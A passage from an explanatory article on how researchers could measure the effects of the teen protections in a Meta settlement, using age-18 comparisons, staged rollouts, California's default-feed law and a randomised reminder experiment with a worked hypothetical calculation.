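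Researchers could also compare people just under 18 with people just over 18, since the protections end at that age and the two groups are otherwise much alike. If the night block works, use between midnight and 6 a.m. should jump at 18. Teen Accounts already treated under-18s differently before the settlement, so researchers would need to subtract whatever jump existed then. 17-year-olds who gave Meta an adult's birth date would also distort the comparison. The result would show the effect of all the rules together, and only on teenagers close to 18.

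Meta is introducing some protections in December 2026 and others in 2027, so comparing the stages might show which ones matter. If TikTok and YouTube join, the move to one hour per app would be another test. California may provide the best test of defaults. If its law takes full effect, children there would start with a non-personalised feed, while children in most other states would only have the option of one. Comparing the two groups could show how much the default matters.

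The most informative experiment would use the reminders that Meta already has to send about the non-personalised feed. Meta could send them to a random half of teenagers a month early. Suppose that 4% of those without a reminder use the feed and 10% of those with one do, and that the reminded group spends an average of 1.2 minutes less per day on Instagram. Dividing by the extra 6%, as in the calculation for the sleep reminders, gives:

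effect on those who switched because of the reminder = 1.2 / 0.06 = 20 minutes less per day

This would estimate the effect of the feed on people who use it willingly. But if Mosseri is right about friends, the estimate would be too small, because some of the effect would spread to the teenagers who don't get a reminder.

The settlement also sets up an independent research foundation, to which Meta will give data from users who consent. This data could be more useful to researchers than anything an audit produces. But teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't, and Meta's data alone can't show whether a teenager who reached the limit went to bed or opened TikTok. Researchers would need records of total phone use, or at least of sleep. They would also need to ask teenagers whether they felt more in control and whether they would choose to keep the limits. Asking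 again after the teenagers turn 18 would be better still, because researchers could then see what they did without the limits.
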